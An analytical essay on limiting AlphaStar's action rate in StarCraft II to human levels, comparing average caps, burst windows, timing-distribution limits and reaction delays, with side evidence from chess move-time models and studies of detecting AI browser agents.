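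Observers also suspected that his keyboard was repeating commands for him. His average was not far below MaNa's peak, and one Reddit user read the top of his range on DeepMind's chart as 2,000 APM. Players can set up such repeats by editing the file that stores their keyboard settings. In *Rapid Fire Question*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, a player explains that this is done by adding letter keys to the line that normally makes a left click choose an order's target. Holding down one of these keys then repeats the order without any clicking. The player adds that most tournaments allow it.

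DeepMind's clarification confirmed the suspicion. Averaging over a whole match therefore limits the effect of occasional errors only, because a keyboard setting that inflates the action count throughout the game inflates the average just as much.

One participant complained that a graph in the broadcast had pooled TLO's figures with MaNa's. The complaint doesn't apply to the chart in DeepMind's written announcement, which has a separate line for each player. Pooling would have made AlphaStar look much slower by comparison, because the midpoint of the two professionals' averages is 534 APM, nearly twice AlphaStar's 277, while MaNa's average alone was only 1.4 times AlphaStar's.

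Pooling would distort the comparison of bursts even more. If the combined human range reached 2,000 APM because of TLO's repeating keys, a burst of 1,000 by AlphaStar would look ordinary, even if MaNa never came near that speed. Separate lines avoid this only for readers who know to disregard TLO's line, and DeepMind didn't explain his figures until its later clarification.

### What DeepMind conceded

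Vinyals later accepted part of the criticism. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the cutoff was "probably set a bit too high" and that some agents had combined great precision with action rates that were perhaps slightly too high. He explained that the agents' action rates looked human after they learned from human games, but once they began training against each other, there was almost no guarantee that their speed or precision would stay at a human level.

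He still defended the limits as a reasonable first attempt. StarCraft researchers had no clear rule for how fast an agent could act, and the professionals and other players DeepMind asked mostly felt that AlphaStar played like a person. He thought a full model of human muscles, imprecision and tiredness would be quite difficult to build.

DeepMind nevertheless tightened its restrictions before AlphaStar played on the public servers, as Scientific American reported in October 2019. The *Nature* version was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 APM, less than half the rate the December limits allowed over five seconds. This limit is also slightly below AlphaStar's average in the December matches, though the two figures may not count actions in the same way.

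## The view that the shortest bursts must be limited

A fight in StarCraft can be over in a few seconds, so many critics concluded that a limit on an agent's speed has to apply over periods of a few seconds or less. Aleksi Pietikäinen argued this most fully, in an article published within days of the January 2019 broadcast. Boing Boing quoted his three claims, which were that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind had tried and failed to rule out physically impossible play and probably knew it had failed, and that AlphaStar was so fast because it could not unlearn a bad habit of human players.

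By his figures, AlphaStar stayed above 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and passed 1,500 for fractions of a second, while even the fastest person can't sustain more than about 500 for longer than a second or two. In *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young recommended the article. He accepted the AI and even the match conditions, and objected only to DeepMind's claim that the restrictions were human-like.

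### Where the figures come from

Pietikäinen's figures for AlphaStar fit the game's meter rather than DeepMind's count of agent actions. Viewers had also seen about 1,500 APM on that meter. DeepMind explained in an October 2019 footnote that one agent action can add as many as three actions to the game's count. If this was also true in December 2018, 50 agent actions in five seconds could appear as 1,800 APM, so AlphaStar could have produced both figures without breaking its limits.

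A Reddit comment by Vinyals supports this. He said a game without camera movements took about 1,000 moves, or 100 a minute in a ten-minute game. DeepMind published an average of about 280 APM. If that average came from the game's meter, the meter counted nearly three actions for each one the agent took.

The conversion can't explain why AlphaStar's readings exceeded human ones, though, because the meter counts people's commands in the same way.

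Pietikäinen's human ceiling is too low for raw APM but about right for precise actions. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which Serral, one of the best players in the world, made 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of those actions came from pressing or holding a single key to produce new soldiers, so without them Serral's rate was about 400. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any professional he studied exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat, once he set aside redundant clicks and orders to the base.

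### Why the limit was loose

Pietikäinen also tried to explain why DeepMind had allowed such fast bursts. AlphaStar had learned redundant clicking from human games, and an agent with this habit uses up much of its allowance on commands that do nothing. A tight limit would block useful commands along with useless ones, leaving the agent little room to try anything new in a fight. On this account, DeepMind had to loosen the limit, and with further training AlphaStar learned strategies that only work with superhuman bursts.

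Vinyals confirmed the first part on Reddit, where he said the agents sent workers needless orders and flickered the camera early in the game. The rest is conjecture. He said the limits came from human statistics and did not mention raising them to allow for redundant clicks.

The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the accusation of superhuman speed. Redundant clicks use up a five-second allowance only if they fall in the same five seconds as useful ones, so clicking in quiet periods would not have restricted AlphaStar in battle, at least under its shortest limit. If it also clicked redundantly in battle, many of its 1,000 APM did nothing and its effective speed was lower than that. Both claims could still be true at different times. AlphaStar might have wasted actions in battle early in its training, when DeepMind chose the limit, and later learned to use them well.

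People who discussed the article online thought DeepMind could have fixed the problem easily. One suggestion was a tiny penalty for every click. Another was to clean the recordings before training by replaying each game and deleting clicks that made no difference, such as a second order to the same spot or an order that the player replaced before the unit had moved. A penalty per click would have been similar to adjustments DeepMind was already making to rewards for other purposes. Vinyals mentioned that one agent earned a reward of 2 instead of 1 for a win if it had built at least one disruptor, a type of unit.

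Such a penalty acts like λ in the threshold argument, since the agent stops taking any action worth less than the penalty. A very small penalty would remove worthless clicks and leave nearly everything else, including the bursts in battle. It could therefore have made a tighter limit workable, but DeepMind would still have needed the limit.

### The limit of October 2019

Irpan (2019), who works in machine learning and reviewed the matches on his blog, suggested tightening the existing limits, and perhaps adding one over about a second, to see whether AlphaStar would learn new strategies. Its speed did not trouble him much, because earlier bots had used thousands of APM without coming close to professional level. He thought people were angry because DeepMind had promised a human pace and AlphaStar had visibly exceeded it. Nobody would have minded, he thought, if AlphaStar had played at thousands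 of APM throughout, because DeepMind would never have claimed that such a pace was human.

DeepMind tightened the limit for the online matches. In September 2019, Korzekwa understood from the company's description that it had capped actions both per minute and per second. The later paper gives only the limit of 22 non-duplicate actions per five-second window.

Vinyals and colleagues do not define "non-duplicate". Their list of the choices that make up an action includes whether to issue it several times, so a repeated command most likely counts once. An agent that sends its army to the same spot five times would then use only one of its 22 actions. This would largely solve the problem Pietikäinen described, because the agent could keep repeating commands without wasting its allowance. It would also help explain why an agent trained only on human games lost no strength under the new limit,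 though 22 actions may have been enough for it anyway.

However, some repeated commands are useful. Ordering a building to train a soldier five times produces five soldiers. If the limiter counts those five orders as one action, the agent can issue more than 22 useful commands in five seconds, though mostly in production. In combat, repeating an attack order against the same target usually has no further effect.

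The published speeds are compatible with this reading. Twenty-two agent actions in five seconds come to 792 APM if the game counts each one as three actions. The highest speeds that Vinyals and colleagues report for AlphaStar's online games are 755 APM for Terran, 621 for Protoss and 1,192 for Zerg. Only the Zerg figure is above 792. It could be higher because Zerg players often repeat one order many times to produce an army, as Serral did, or because the limiter uses fixed bins or the meter averages over a shorter period.

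DeepMind's limit was also stricter than the game's meter shows, because camera movements counted towards the 22 actions. Vinyals had said on Reddit that including them doubled or tripled the number of moves in a game. If AlphaStar moved its camera that often online, only seven to 11 of its 22 actions would have been commands to units or buildings. But in a fight that fit on one screen, it could leave the camera still and use all 22 on its units.

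The limit still allows a burst of all 22 actions in about a second. AlphaStar's actual bursts may have been slower, because it took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. If it had to finish one such cycle before starting the next, 22 actions would take about 2.4 seconds, a rate of 545 agent actions a minute. That is still about twice the 264 a minute that the limit seems to allow.

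TLO, who had lost to AlphaStar in December, advised DeepMind on the new restrictions and became a co-author of the paper. In a statement published with the paper, he said that AlphaStar now felt very different from the version in the January show match. He found its control excellent and precise, but said it "doesn't feel superhuman" and that a person could theoretically achieve everything AlphaStar did. With its limited camera, it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once.

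TLO helped design the restrictions he was judging, and his statement describes how the games felt, so it is weak evidence about the size of the bursts. MaNa was not an author, though DeepMind thanked him for his advice. He had attributed his own defeats to AlphaStar's mechanics, but in DeepMind's October announcement he said that its action caps and camera restrictions made for compelling games. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar online, and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat. He examined only some of the available replays, which may be why his figure is well below the maxima in the paper.

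### Spacing the agent's decisions

Irpan's one-second limit would have reduced the remaining burst. If the agent could take at most eight actions in any second (480 APM), as well as at most 22 in five seconds, it would need about 2.3 seconds for its 22 actions instead of one second. But it could still take eight actions in the first third of a second. Any limit that allows more than one action per window still allows some burst within the window.

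A designer can avoid this by fixing how often the agent decides. In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment, the software through which agents play the game. The accompanying paper, *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that acted once every eight frames, which it equates with about 180 APM. At 45 milliseconds a frame, eight frames take 360 milliseconds, so the rate is closer to 167 decisions a minute. As with any minimum gap, the agents couldn't save decisions for later. Selecting units and giving them an order were also separate actions, so commanding a new group took two decisions. AlphaStar waited about as long on average, 370 milliseconds, but it chose each wait itself, so it could act much faster in a fight.

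Longer intervals restrict the agent further. An agent that decides every two seconds makes only 30 decisions a minute and may take up to two seconds to respond to an attack. It could hardly control units individually in a battle unless each decision issued several commands. Vinyals and colleagues mention agents that learned to play the full game with hand-crafted, high-level actions. If such an action gives separate orders to a dozen units, limiting how often the agent decides does not limit its speed in combat, and the designer would also have to limit the number of commands per decision.

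The next table shows the most actions each design allows in a stretch of play. The window limits use sliding windows. The counts are of agent actions, except in the last two rows, where they are of decisions.

| Design | 1 second | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 22 | 50 | 300 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | 22 | 22 | about 264 |
| October 2019 limit plus at most 8 per second | 8 | 22 | about 264 |
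| One decision every 8 time-steps | 3 | 14 | 167 |
| One decision every 2 seconds | 1 | 3 | 30 |

DeepMind's redesign halved the maximum number of actions AlphaStar could take in five seconds but, at least on paper, did not change the maximum in one second. The eight-step interval cuts the one-second maximum from 22 actions to three, while cutting the one-minute maximum by only about a third.

### What a strict limit forbids

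A strict limit on peaks also rules out speeds that people reach. Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals and found that they often reached 550 to 600 APM over five seconds outside combat. Serral's ten-second stretch at 600 APM, or 100 commands, came just after two battles, while he was catching up on work at his base and finishing off the fighting. An agent restricted to one command every 360 milliseconds would need 36 seconds to issue that many.

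A burst limit hinders an agent less than this suggests, because an agent doesn't need all the commands a person does. For example, an agent with a list of its units has no reason to copy MaNa's rapid switching between control groups. Many of Serral's commands were repeats, which the October 2019 limit probably counted once. A limit that counted every repeat as a new action would force the agent to spread such production orders over a much longer time.

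Exempting repeats doesn't help with varied work, however. After a battle, a player may need to send new workers to several bases, place buildings and regroup survivors, all with different commands. A limit low enough to prevent superhuman control in combat may also slow the agent here, where speed is less controversial. A designer could allow more actions outside combat, but would then need a rule for when combat begins. Korzekwa had difficulty drawing that line even from replays, because the fastest human bursts in battle tended to mix fighting with production.

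A limit at the human peak also lets an agent reach that peak every time. Irpan gives an example from OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2 with a reaction time of 250 milliseconds, which is within human limits. One human opponent chose a character who had to jump in close to attack. The agents disabled the character every time he jumped into range, which made the strategy useless. A person might manage this once, but Irpan would never expect anyone to do it consistently.

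## The view that the whole pattern of human timing should be matched

A limit set at the human peak controls how fast an agent may act but not how often it may act at that speed. Adding a cap on the mean does not help much, because the agent can lower its mean by slowing down when speed matters little. Any single limit leaves other parts of the agent's timing unconstrained. One response is to limit the whole distribution of speeds, so that the agent may reach 600 APM only as often as people do, and likewise for every other speed.

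### Two versions of the limit

A *one-sided limit* forbids the agent to be faster than people but lets it be slower. To set one, a designer cuts recordings of human play into periods of length w and works out the action rate in each. Let H_w(r) be the share of periods in which people exceed the rate r, and A_w(r) the same share for the agent. The limit requires

A_w(r) ≤ H_w(r) for every rate r and every length w.

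This is the same as comparing percentiles. The 99th percentile is the rate that 99% of periods do not exceed. Under a one-sided limit, the agent's rate at every percentile can be at most the human rate at that percentile.

A *closeness limit* restricts differences in both directions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_A(x) is the probability that the agent's pause between two actions has length x, and p_H(x) the probability for people, the limit requires

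D(A‖H) = Σ p_A(x) ln[p_A(x)/p_H(x)] ≤ ε.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when the agent often uses pauses that people rarely use. The designer chooses ε, the largest divergence allowed.

The same formula works for action rates. In the invented example below, a person and two agents each play at one of three speeds in every five-second period.

| Speed over five seconds | Person | Steady agent | Bursting agent |
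|---|---|---|---|
| 120 APM | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| 240 APM | 59.5% | 60% | 44% |
| 600 APM | 0.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Mean | 194 APM | 192 APM | 192 APM |
| 99th percentile | 240 APM | 240 APM | 600 APM |
| Divergence from the person | 0 | 0.005 | 0.087 |

Both agents have a lower mean speed than the person, and neither exceeds the person's top speed, so both would pass a mean cap and a five-second limit set at the human figures. But over ten ten-minute games, the person reaches 600 APM about six times, while the bursting agent does so about 50 times. A one-sided limit excludes the bursting agent at the 99th percentile, and a closeness limit with ε at 0.05 also excludes it.

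The two versions give different results for slow agents. An agent that plays at 120 APM in every period easily satisfies the one-sided limit, but its divergence from the person is 0.92, more than ten times that of the bursting agent. If the aim is to stop an agent from winning on speed, there is no reason to forbid such an agent. A closeness limit makes more sense for a practice partner that should feel like a person.

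A closeness limit on single pauses also ignores their order. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 pauses, of which 100 last 50 milliseconds and 900 last 330 milliseconds. If the short pauses come one at a time, with nine long ones between them, the agent's rate stays close to 200 APM. If the short pauses all come together, the agent plays at 1,200 APM for five seconds. Both cases have the same mean and histogram of pauses, so the designer has to compare rates over windows of several lengths, or whole sequences of pauses.

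Enforcing any of this during play is awkward. A limiter can slow an agent down by dropping actions, but it cannot make a slow agent act. For a one-sided limit, it could count the periods spent at each speed and tighten the cap once the agent has used up its share. In the example, though, the human share of 600 APM periods is 0.6 of a period per game. If the agent can carry over unused allowance, it can save up six bursts over ten games and use them all in one important match, just as an agent under a mean cap saves its actions for a battle.

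### AlphaStar's learned waits

AlphaStar came closer to matching human timing than its published limits suggest. Each of its actions specified how long to wait before its next look at the game, along with the type of command, the units and the target. AlphaStar learned to choose all of these from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At each step of a recording, training raised the probability of what the player had done, including the wait. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

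The resulting *imitation policy* gives a probability for every possible wait, not just an average, based on everything the agent has observed so far in the game. It can learn that players wait longer while saving money for a building than while retreating under fire. Later training penalized AlphaStar for departing from human play, using the KL divergence from this policy as the penalty. Since each action includes a wait, the penalty discouraged inhuman waits as well as inhuman strategies.

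Some evidence suggests that learning from human games kept AlphaStar near human habits. Its interface let it select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do only clumsily with control groups. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit this ability, and they credit what it had learned from human games. However, they rely on a statement by the professional player TLO, and selecting units from afar may have given it little advantage.

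DeepMind also used the penalty to help the agent find good strategies. StarCraft has so many possible strategies that an agent exploring at random would hardly ever find a good one, and staying near human play kept it trying sensible ones. In a simplified experiment, adding the penalty to an agent that had started from human games raised its internal rating from 1,020 to 1,400. By DeepMind's rating formula, it would beat the agent without the penalty in about 83% of games. Among agents trained only on human games, adding learned waits to a basic design raised the win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 7% to 36%. DeepMind had good reason to set the penalty at the level that produced the strongest agent, which may not be the level that produces human timing.

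### Why a penalty is not a limit

An agent under a limit cannot exceed it, whereas an agent under a penalty can exceed it at a price. In simplified form, AlphaStar's training maximised

E[result] − β × (total divergence from the imitation policy),

where the result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Each percentage point of winning probability is therefore worth 0.02.

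Suppose that in some fights the imitation policy chooses the shortest wait 1% of the time, and training raises this to 50%. The divergence is then about 1.6 per decision, or 65 over a fight of 40 decisions. If β is 0.001 (an invented figure), the penalty for the burst is 0.065, and the agent gains from the burst if it adds more than about three percentage points to the chance of winning. In StarCraft, a well-controlled battle can easily add more than that. Vinyals acknowledged that there was almost no guarantee of human speed once the agents began training against each other.

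If β were ten times higher, the same burst would be worthwhile only if it added 32 points. But the penalty applies to the whole action, so a β this high would also keep the agent close to the strategies of the people it had learned from, and DeepMind wanted it to surpass them. A designer could avoid this by penalizing unusual waits more heavily than unusual commands. A large enough gain would still make bursting worthwhile, because a network of this kind gives every wait a nonzero probability, which keeps the divergence finite.

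The designer could turn the penalty into a limit by drawing each wait at random from the imitation policy and letting training change only the rest of the action. The agent's waits would then match human waits as closely as the imitation policy could in each situation. The agent could still seek out situations in which people act quickly, and make better use of every action. AlphaStar's only hard limit on speed was less strict than this, since the limiter just capped it at 22 actions per five seconds.

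Outsiders can only partly check how closely AlphaStar's timing matched human timing. Vinyals and colleagues published the distribution of action rates for both AlphaStar and people, including the 99.9th percentiles, which allows a rough one-sided comparison. For waits, they published only AlphaStar's distribution, which ranges from near zero to about two seconds, so outsiders can't calculate how far it diverges from the human one.

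### Identical histograms, different fights

The main objection to matching the overall spread of human speeds is that the agent can still choose when to be fast. Suppose two players both reach 600 APM in 0.5% of their five-second periods, and their speed distributions also match at every other speed and window length. One reaches 600 APM in the opening, flicking between workers and the main building as MaNa did, while the other reaches it only when armies meet. If the first player is the human reference, the second satisfies both versions of the limit but has a large advantage in combat.

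The threshold argument implies that an agent trained to win will tend to use its permitted bursts where they help most, whether the rule limits total actions or periods of high speed. A limit based on human play also allows more useful fast action than humans achieve, because many of the fast periods in the human histogram contain clicks that do nothing. An agent that doesn't make these clicks can use the whole allowance for fighting.

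The answer is to make the comparison within each kind of situation. If s stands for the situation, the closeness limit becomes

D(p_A(x | s)‖p_H(x | s)) ≤ ε for every s,

and the one-sided limit changes in the same way. Bursts in the opening then no longer entitle an agent to bursts in battle.

A limit conditional on the situation takes far more data than a single histogram. A 99th percentile based on only one or two fast periods is unreliable, so suppose the designer wants ten periods above it, which means 1,000 periods in all. A ten-minute game has 120 five-second periods, so nine games are enough for a single histogram. But if a situation arises in only one period in a thousand, such as a fight on two fronts with a particular mix of units, collecting 1,000 examples of it takes a million periods, or more than 8,000 games. DeepMind's collection of replays was large enough for that. Nobody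 has 8,000 comparable games by MaNa, so a conditional limit more or less forces the designer to base the human reference on many players instead of one.

Someone also has to decide which situations are alike. If "combat" is one category, an agent can act slowly in skirmishes that don't matter and fast in the battle that decides the game, and its combat histogram will still look human. Finer categories prevent this but leave fewer human examples in each. A neural network such as AlphaStar's imitation policy groups situations implicitly, by generalising from the games it was trained on. It is least reliable in positions that people rarely reach, and an agent that plays better than people, or just differently, will reach many of them.

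A conditional limit can also let an agent act faster overall than people do. Suppose people play at 400 APM in fights and 150 otherwise, and spend 15% of the game fighting. Their average is about 188 APM. An agent that matches both speeds but attacks constantly, spending 40% of the game fighting, averages 250. A person who attacked that often might also average 250, but they would get tired, and the human data contain few examples of anyone trying. A careful designer might therefore keep a limit on the overall spread alongside the conditional one.

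### Thinking time in chess

Conditional timing is easier to test in chess, because players make one move at a time and a clock records how long each move takes. A small group of researchers builds chess engines that imitate people, which serve as practice partners and help to catch cheats. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes one such engine, Allie, which predicts how many seconds a person would take over each move. Allie was trained to minimise the squared error of this prediction, which teaches a model the average time for a situation but not the spread. If half of all players recapture a piece after one second and the other half after nine, the best prediction by this measure is five seconds, which no player takes.

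In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) predict a full distribution of move times instead. For every legal move, their model gives a separate probability for each of 121 one-second bins, from zero to two minutes. They trained it on 1.8 billion positions from the website Lichess, with the players' remaining time and recent pace among its inputs. For comparison, they trained a nearly identical model without these timing inputs and tested both on about 1.5 million positions from later games.

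| Time left on the clock | People's average | Model with the clock | Model without the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

The model without the clock has the same flaw that a single histogram would have. It has learned a blend of relaxed and hurried play and applies it everywhere, so its errors are largest when people depart furthest from their usual pace, as StarCraft players do in battles.

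The pause also depends on what the player is about to do. The model's average error was 2.33 seconds with the move as an input and 3.75 seconds with the terms for the move removed. Dziwniel and Lu mention that people who played Allie online complained about it thinking too long when there was only one reasonable move. An action limit for StarCraft would also need to vary with the action, since pressing a key to train another soldier takes a person much less time than picking one damaged unit out of a crowd.

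People also make more mistakes when they are short of time. In positions where they had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, and the model with the clock blundered on 11.4%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the model the same positions but told it there was plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. An agent that copied only the human pauses would move as hurriedly as a person in time trouble, but without the extra mistakes.

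These results show that conditional timing can be learned when data are abundant, but they don't carry over directly to a game like StarCraft. Lichess records time in whole seconds, and Dziwniel and Lu acknowledge that this makes their timing data noisiest where play is fastest. AlphaStar could fit all 22 of its permitted actions into a single one-second bin. Dziwniel and Lu compared their model only with recorded games, and have not tested whether it feels human to an opponent.

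### What gives agents away

Research on detecting AI agents that operate a web browser provides another check on timing, because detection relies on whatever differences remain between agents and people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven such agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website that recorded their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Three of the agents typed with average gaps between keys of 1.39, 5.31 and 9.52 milliseconds. Even the slowest of the three typed about 1,100 keys a minute, including the time each key was held down. The students' gaps were much longer and varied much more, so both the mean and the spread distinguished these agents from the students.

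A classifier using 50 behavioural measurements told the seven agents and the people apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.9994. F1 combines how many cases a classifier catches with how often its detections are correct, and 1 is perfect. The result shows how far current software is from human timing, but these agents were hardly trying to pass for human, so it doesn't show how hard that timing would be to match.

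Wang and colleagues also found that the pauses a website records can differ from those the agent's code sets. The code of one agent, Browser Use, sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key down for 1 millisecond. The website recorded average gaps of 5.31 milliseconds and average holds of 10.19 milliseconds, probably because the browser queued commands and processed them in batches. A limit that compares an agent's pauses with people's therefore has to measure both at the same point.

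Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, expected pauses to reveal AI agents. A language model that controls a browser has to stop and compute, then sends several commands at once, which should produce many gaps under a second and many much longer ones. They recorded 1,025 sessions of Anthropic's model Claude carrying out web tasks and designed several measurements to capture this pattern. None of these was needed, because two other measurements were enough to detect every agent, how often the mouse reported movement and how much the length of clicks varied.

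The agents' clicks lasted less than two milliseconds, so timing did matter, but on a finer scale than the pauses between actions. In 524 further sessions, the agents replayed real human mouse paths with human timing. The detector still caught all of them, because the automation software did not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. However, the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and so include no typing or scrolling. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test using only measurements shared by the CAPTCHAs and the agents' tasks, and got the same result for agents, but we can't tell from their data how people pause during ordinary browsing.

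Pauses matter more for telling one model from another. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same software, and trained a classifier to identify the model from its actions and the gaps between them. Its F1 score for individual models reached 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The most useful clues were how much the gaps varied, the average gap before a click and the time before the first action. Adding random delays made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy because it then relied more on where the models clicked and which keys they used.

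Matching people's pauses would therefore not make an agent act like a person in other respects, and a designer who wanted an undetectable agent would have to match much more. A speed limit doesn't need to go that far, because some signs of an agent, such as missing mouse movements, don't help it win. Precise clicks can win a fight even at human speed, and they don't show up in a histogram of pauses.

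The browser studies also suggest how long it takes to judge a pattern. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 of 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A StarCraft agent at 200 APM would produce 100 actions in half a minute, but the fights that matter may last only a few seconds each. A referee could therefore learn an agent's usual rhythm within one game but still need many games to find out whether it fights at a human pace.

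## The view that human physical limits should be imposed instead

The human body limits how fast people can play. They need time to notice an event and to move their hands to a target, and they can look at only part of the game at once. Some of AlphaStar's critics wanted DeepMind to build these limits into the agent and let them determine its action rate. A designer with a good model of eyes, nerves and hands would have less need to choose between limiting the agent's average action rate, its rate within a time window, and the whole distribution of its rates.

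Such a rule works like a minimum gap whose length depends on the actions. If g(a, b) is the time a hand needs to get from action a to action b, the rule is

t_(k+1) − t_k ≥ g(a_k, a_(k+1)).

Under this rule, the agent can't save up actions, just as a person's hand moves no faster after resting for a minute. The required gap between actions can be short for pressing the same key twice and long for clicking on a small moving target, so the rule fits human play better than a single fixed gap does.

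Imposing human physical limits would not hold down an agent's average speed. MaNa averaged 270 APM but reached 615 over five seconds, so his hands could go much faster than his average. He presumably slowed down because he had to think, had nothing urgent to do or would have got tired. An agent with hands like his that never tired could play near his top speed all game.

### Reaction delays

The simplest physical constraint is a *reaction delay* between when an agent chooses an action and when the action takes effect. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that play Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that depends heavily on reactions. The agents reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds, while people need over 200. Versions with an added delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped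 sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still faster than a person.

Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, held the agent's actions in a queue so that each took effect a fixed number of steps late. They tested delays of up to 333 milliseconds on six Atari games. Longer delays clearly lowered scores on every game except Ms. Pacman, where the results were mixed. Agents also did worse with delay when they played Melee against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

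A delayed agent does badly because it can't observe the state the game will be in when its action takes effect. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping or stunned, and the best action depends on which. The agent has access to its own queue of pending actions, but the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay. With ten possible actions and a delay of six steps, there are a million possible queues.

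Firoiu and colleagues therefore trained a second network, P, to predict how each action would change the game. Starting from the current state s_0, it works through the d actions in the queue,

s_(i+1) = P(s_i, a_i) for i = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

and the agent chooses its next action for the predicted state s_d. They took the idea from human perception, which seems to make a similar correction, since people see a moving object slightly ahead of its true position in some optical illusions.

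They then tested the agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. They estimated that the average person reacts in about 250 milliseconds and that the fastest plausible reaction time is 200 milliseconds.

| Reaction delay | Prediction | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Whole delay | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Whole delay | 10 | 2 | 5 |

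Firoiu and colleagues describe the predictive agents as close to even with their human opponent, but that overstates their record of five wins in 15 games. The agent without prediction won no games, even though it had trained for longer than the first predictive agent. Prediction can apparently make up for part of a delay's effect, so the same delay handicaps some agents much more than others.

Despite their human reaction times, these agents acted on every second frame, or 1,800 times a minute. Firoiu and colleagues treat the action rate as a separate human limit and note that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute.

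### AlphaStar's delays

An average delay has the same weakness as an average rate, because an agent can still react much faster than the average at times. David Silver explained on Reddit how DeepMind arrived at the average of 350 milliseconds that it announced for AlphaStar in January 2019. AlphaStar looked at the game every 250 milliseconds on average, its neural network took about 50 to compute an action, and communication with the game took another 50. AlphaStar largely chose its own delays, since it could shorten the time between looks whenever it expected a fight. One participant read DeepMind's chart as showing that almost a third of the delays were under 100 milliseconds.

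In the October 2019 version, about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action, and the agent's self-chosen wait averaged 370 milliseconds. A diagram of the system shows a wait of about 200 milliseconds. The average may be higher because a few waits were very long.

If AlphaStar looks at the game every 370 milliseconds, an attack at a random moment comes on average 185 milliseconds before the next look. AlphaStar responds about 110 milliseconds after a look, so its average reaction time would be about 295 milliseconds, rather than the 480 given by adding 110 and 370. If the attack came just before a look, AlphaStar would respond after about 110 milliseconds, faster than any person. By the same reasoning, the January version would average 225 milliseconds instead of 350 if its waits were regular. Irregular waits make the average longer, because a random event is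 more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one.

Vinyals and colleagues list AlphaStar's delays among the constraints they chose to impose, but they attribute the delays to network latency and computing time, so a faster computer would have made AlphaStar react faster. With the queue that Firoiu and colleagues used, the designer sets the delay, and the agent can't shorten it.

### Whether a delay would be enough

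A reader of Korzekwa's article argued that DeepMind could have replaced all its other limits with a signal delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. The reader thought high speed and exact clicks would help the agent little if every command arrived half a second late. The agent would have to plan further ahead, and nobody would need to work out human figures for speed, precision and attention. The reader didn't claim that the delay would make the agent play just like a person, and mainly wanted to push it towards interesting strategies.

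But a delay doesn't limit bursts. If N counts the actions an agent chooses and N_d the actions that take effect after a delay d, then

N_d(s,t] = N(s − d, t − d].

With a delay, every burst still reaches the game at full speed, only later, but the agent has less feedback during the burst. If the delay is 450 milliseconds and the agent sends one command per 45-millisecond time-step, then in a one-second burst of 22 commands it must choose the first ten without seeing any results, and each later one without knowing how the previous nine turned out.

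How much this matters depends on how predictable the fight is. As two armies approach each other, an agent can choose a target for each of 20 soldiers and send all the orders within a second. Most of those targets will still be there half a second later. The agent can also often estimate when a soldier under steady fire will die and order the retreat early. But it can't dodge a shot that lands within 300 milliseconds, or respond at once when the opponent suddenly turns around. A network that predicts the next half second would help with targeting and retreats but much less with sudden events like these, and the one that Firoiu and colleagues built does not model the opponent separately from the rest of the game. They also note that Melee is faster than StarCraft, so the same delay would probably hurt a StarCraft agent less.

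The December 2018 matches also offer some evidence, though it is weak because AlphaStar could shorten its delays in battle. Its announced average delay was not far below the proposed figure, yet viewers still saw bursts of over 1,000 APM on the game's meter. Under a fixed delay of 450 milliseconds, an agent would respond to surprises more slowly than an average person but could still carry out planned bursts that no person could. These differences might cancel out in the results, but the agent would win and lose fights for different reasons than a person does.

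### Aim that worsens with speed

To prevent planned bursts, a designer has to model the physical limits of the human hand. Several participants in DeepMind's Reddit session suggested that AlphaStar's clicks should become less accurate as they came faster. One proposed that a click only 100 milliseconds after the last should land at random within a wide area, while a click after ten seconds should be exact.

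*Fitts's law*, which the psychologist Paul Fitts described in 1954, gives this trade-off a formula. In a common modern form, the average time a person needs to move to a target is

T = a + b log₂(D/W + 1),

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants measured for a particular person and device. Suppose that a and b are both 100 milliseconds. To reach a target 100 pixels wide from 700 pixels away, a player needs 100 + 100 × log₂ 8, or 400 milliseconds. A steady stream of such clicks comes to 150 a minute.

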